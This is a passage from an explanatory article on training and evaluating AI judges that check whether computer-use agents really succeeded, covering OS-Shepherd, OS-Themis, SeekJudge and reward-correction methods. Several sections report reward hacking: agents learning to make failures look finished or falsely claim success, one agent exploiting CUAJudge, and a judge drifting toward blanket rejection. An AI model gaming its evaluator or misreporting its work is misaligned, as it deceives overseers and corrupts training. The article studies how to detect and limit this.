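The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model trains on examples paired with the desired answers. Sun and colleagues started with the open model Qwen3.5-9B. Each of the 96,600 samples contains the record of a run, followed by a judge's explanation and verdict, which the model learns to reproduce. A run can supply two samples, one with only the verdict and one that also rates efficiency and alignment. The explanations come mostly from Gemini 3.1 Pro, because mixing judges' styles made early training unstable. Where Gemini's verdict differed from the agreed label, the team used the explanation of a judge whose verdict matched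 the label.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning on about 3,100 runs, mostly false successes. Sun and colleagues chose runs that the model usually misjudged but sometimes got right when they sampled its answers at random. For each run, the model writes eight answers, which earn these rewards:

- 1.0 for the right verdict in the required format
- 0.1 for the wrong verdict in the required format
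- 0 for an answer in any other format

The training method, GRPO, then compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If three of the eight verdicts are right and all eight follow the format, the right ones have an advantage of about +1.29 and the wrong ones about −0.77. Training then makes the right verdicts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that run, so it helps to choose runs that the model judges correctly only some of the time.

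In this stage, a verdict counts as right if it matches the label the strong judges agreed on, rather than a human label. The false successes in the set are therefore ones that those judges had already labelled as failures. If they had all labelled a failed run as a success, the model would receive the full reward for accepting it too.

### What the training changed

| | Qwen3.5-9B before training | OS-Shepherd-9B |
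|---|---|---|
| Full set: accuracy | 76.7% | 86.1% |
| Success recall | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| Fail recall | 59.9% | 86.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 79.4% | 86.3% |
| Hard set: accuracy | 39.4% | 60.2% |
| Success recall | 97.7% | 66.3% |
| Fail recall | 14.1% | 57.6% |
| Balanced accuracy | 55.9% | 61.9% |

On the hard set, the judge went from rejecting 28 of the 198 failures to rejecting 114, and from accepting 84 of the 86 successes to accepting 57. Balanced accuracy rose by six points, so the judge got better at telling successes from failures, but most of the change is that it became stricter.

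Sun and colleagues attribute most of the gain in accuracy to the first stage. The second mainly changes the type of error the judge makes, with fewer wrong acceptances and more wrong rejections. This isn't surprising, because most of the runs used in the second stage are failures and the reward depends only on the verdict and its format. A model can increase its reward by outputting "fail" more often, without examining the runs any better.

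*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes an extreme case of this in a model trained to judge computer programs. Failures made up 85% of its training pool. When the reward depended only on the verdict, the judge's rewards rose during training, but its accuracy on separate examples stayed between 56% and 58%, and it largely stopped using its tools to test the programs. In the full version of the method, the judge earns most of the credit for a rejection only if it finds an input that breaks the program. Sun and colleagues reduced the risk by keeping some ordinary successes in the second stage, and OS-Shepherd's balanced accuracy shows that it didn't collapse in this way. They could also require the judge to point to evidence of failure before it earns the full reward.

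Using a larger model helped little. OS-Shepherd-35B went through the same two stages and reached a balanced accuracy of 64.3% on the hard set, 2.4 points above the 9B model, but its accuracy on the full set was slightly lower. The model is available on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as OS-Copilot's *OS-Shepherd-35B-A3B*, and its model card lists the same results.

The strictness carries over to other benchmarks. OS-Shepherd-9B's verdicts matched those of the scripts in OSWorld, AndroidWorld and WebArena more often than the verdicts of any general open model that Sun and colleagues tested, including one 44 times its size. It caught many more failures on OSWorld and AndroidWorld than before, although its balanced accuracy was about the same.

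Wan and colleagues tested OS-Shepherd-9B on their own 278 difficult runs, where it had 74.2% precision and 63.4% recall. SeekJudge had lower precision (68.6%) but much higher recall (80.8%), and so a higher F1 score (74.2% to 68.4%). But F1 doesn't count correctly rejected failures. Based on the published figures, OS-Shepherd wrongly accepted about 24% of the failures and SeekJudge about 41%, so both have a balanced accuracy of about 70%.

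### Why false acceptances do more harm in training

In an evaluation, a false success only inflates the score, but in training it can lead to more false successes. If a judge accepts a run in which the agent got stuck, saved the file anyway and claimed success, the agent will learn to produce more runs of that kind for the judge to accept.

A wrong rejection slows learning but doesn't grow in this way, because the agent gains nothing by producing more rejected successes.

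The usual mathematics treats the two errors as equally bad. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty rewards in reinforcement learning, gives a formula for methods that compare attempts within a group. Errors multiply the training signal by

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

On OSReward's full set, J is 0.80 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.76 for Gemini 3 Flash, 0.73 for OS-Shepherd-9B and 0.59 for the untrained Qwen3.5-9B. OS-Shepherd-9B's J is only 0.24 on the hard set, so its verdicts there would give an agent little guidance.

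An appendix to *OS-Themis* derives the same quantity but recommends giving up some recall for higher precision. That trade can lower J. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of successes and 20% of failures, and a stricter prompt lowers these rates to 80% and 15%. For an agent that succeeds a fifth of the time, precision rises from 53% to 57%, but J falls from 0.70 to 0.65. By this formula, a stricter prompt helps only if it lowers the acceptance rate by fewer percentage points for successes than for failures.

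*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested random errors by corrupting the rewards of a model learning to write code. The model's best score was 0.892 when 5% of failures were wrongly accepted and 5% of successes wrongly rejected, and 0.869 when both rates were 30%. Accepting half of the failures and rejecting 5% of the successes gave 0.878, while swapping those rates gave 0.896. Nearly all of these figures come from single training runs, and the authors warn that such differences don't establish a general preference for precision over recall.

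These results are reassuring only about random errors. The formula assumes that a judge is equally likely to accept any failed run, but real judges accept failures that look finished. An agent can learn to make its failures look that way, which is the main reason to worry more about false acceptances.

### Agents trained on judges' verdicts

Sun and colleagues test OS-Shepherd only as a judge and don't train any agents with it. Evidence about how training on verdicts affects agents therefore has to come from other judges, starting with OS-Themis, which researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory and several universities released in March 2026.

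OS-Themis divides the judging among four roles, all played by general-purpose models:

1. A selector picks the steps that matter and writes down what each should have achieved.
2. A verifier compares the screenshots before and after each of these steps.
3. A reviewer looks for missing or overly lenient checks and sends them back for revision.
4. A judge reads the whole exchange and gives the verdict.

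The reviewer mainly makes OS-Themis stricter. On 1,409 runs that the developers labelled with benchmark scripts, adding the reviewer raised precision from 85.7% to 92.8% and lowered recall from 88.4% to 82.3%. These figures imply that the share of failed runs wrongly accepted fell from about 15% to 6%, a slightly larger drop than the one in recall.

The researchers then trained two Qwen agents on 96 phone tasks, with four attempts at each, and scored them with AndroidWorld's scripts:

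| Source of rewards | 4B agent | 8B agent |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.3% | 47.6% |
| SEAgent's trained judge | 47.8% | 50.0% |
| ZeroGUI's method, 235B judge | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| OS-Themis, 8B judge | 50.9% | 53.4% |
| OS-Themis, 235B judge | 51.3% | 54.7% |

Every judge helped, and the small version of OS-Themis did nearly as well as the large one, which is encouraging for the use of smaller judges. But one percentage point on AndroidWorld is only slightly more than one task, and the table gives a single result for each combination, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Training the 4B agent on 1,024 tasks instead of 96 raised its score to 55.6%.

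The study does not include an agent trained with rewards from scripts for comparison. In the phone experiment by Wang and colleagues, described earlier, rewards from scripts produced a better agent than rewards from any of three model judges.

OS-Themis also worked as a filter. Its developers collected 15,110 phone runs and fine-tuned the same two agents on the runs it accepted, which raised their scores by 6.9 and 5.0 points. Training on all the runs lowered both agents' scores. Pan and colleagues' agents had improved even on unfiltered runs, so how much a filter matters probably depends on the quality of the runs.

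### Correcting the rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan trained agents on verdicts from Qwen2-VL-7B, a small judge that saw only the final screenshot. They measured its errors on separate tasks and replaced each verdict r, which is 1 or 0, with

corrected reward = (r − false positive rate) / J

If a judge accepts 30% of failures and 95% of successes, an accepted run now gets a reward of 1.08 and a rejected run gets −0.46. These rewards average 1 for true successes and 0 for true failures.

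| Benchmark | No training | Raw verdicts | Corrected rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 8.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| OSWorld | 28.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |

These figures are for agents trained separately on each operating system. The raw verdicts helped on all three, even though the judge was weak by current standards, and the correction added another five points on average.

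Why the correction helped this much is unclear. It gives every accepted run the same reward, whether its success is real or false. Sumyk and Kosovan note that such rescaling shouldn't change the direction of learning on average, though it can affect how stable training is. The gain may therefore come from the effect on stability or from chance. In GRPO, which subtracts the group mean and divides by the spread, the correction would cancel out.

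### When the agent learns to satisfy the judge

Wan and colleagues compared judges directly with scripts. They trained two agents on OSWorld tasks in Chrome, presentations and the operating system, using four sources of reward, and scored the agents on new tasks with OSWorld's scripts. For one agent, they also recorded the judge's and the script's verdicts on every training run. One judge, CUAJudge, reads many screenshots in a single request.

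| Source of rewards | Success on new tasks, both agents | Rise in pass rate by the reward source, one agent | Rise in pass rate by the scripts, same agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's scripts | 26.5% | 16.0 points | 16.0 points |
| SeekJudge | 29.8% | 13.7 points | 9.5 points |
| CUAJudge | 24.8% | 30.1 points | 5.1 points |
| OS-Themis | 24.1% | 7.9 points | 5.0 points |

The agent trained on CUAJudge's verdicts improved greatly when CUAJudge scored it, but the scripts confirmed only about a sixth of that gain. Some of the 25-point gap may be correct work that the scripts failed. But the gap is large, and this agent did worse on new tasks than the agent trained on the scripts' verdicts. It had most likely learned to produce runs that CUAJudge accepted.

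CUAJudge was stricter than the scripts when training began, with a pass rate 7.4 points lower, but after only 75 updates its pass rate was 17.7 points higher. A developer who had tested it on the untrained agent's runs would have had little reason to expect it to be too lenient.

OS-Themis's scores stayed well below the scripts' scores throughout, so the agent found few ways to exploit it. But the agent also learned little, which is the risk with a judge that fails to reward many successes.

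The agents trained with SeekJudge did best on new tasks, even though scripts did the scoring. The agents trained with scripts did better on the training tasks, so they may have learned what those particular scripts check. SeekJudge also gives graded scores, which can distinguish between two failed attempts, while the other methods give only a yes or no.

SeekJudge beat the scripts in a comparison that used only 58 new tasks. It was also not independent of the scripts, because Wan and colleagues had adjusted its scoring beforehand using about 1,000 runs labelled by OSWorld's scripts. In the one setting they tested without that adjustment, SeekJudge still beat the scripts, by 36.5% to 30.4%.

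OS-Shepherd might behave like any of these judges in training. It catches more deceptive failures than most cheap models, but it still accepted 42% of those in the hard set, and its own training included no agent that was being trained to pass its checks. Wan and colleagues' method of tracking two pass rates would test this well. The developer would train an agent on OS-Shepherd's verdicts and, every few updates, have scripts or people grade a sample of the same runs. If OS-Shepherd's pass rate rose much faster than the pass rate from scripts or people, the developer could stop training before the agent learned to mislead OS-Shepherd more often.
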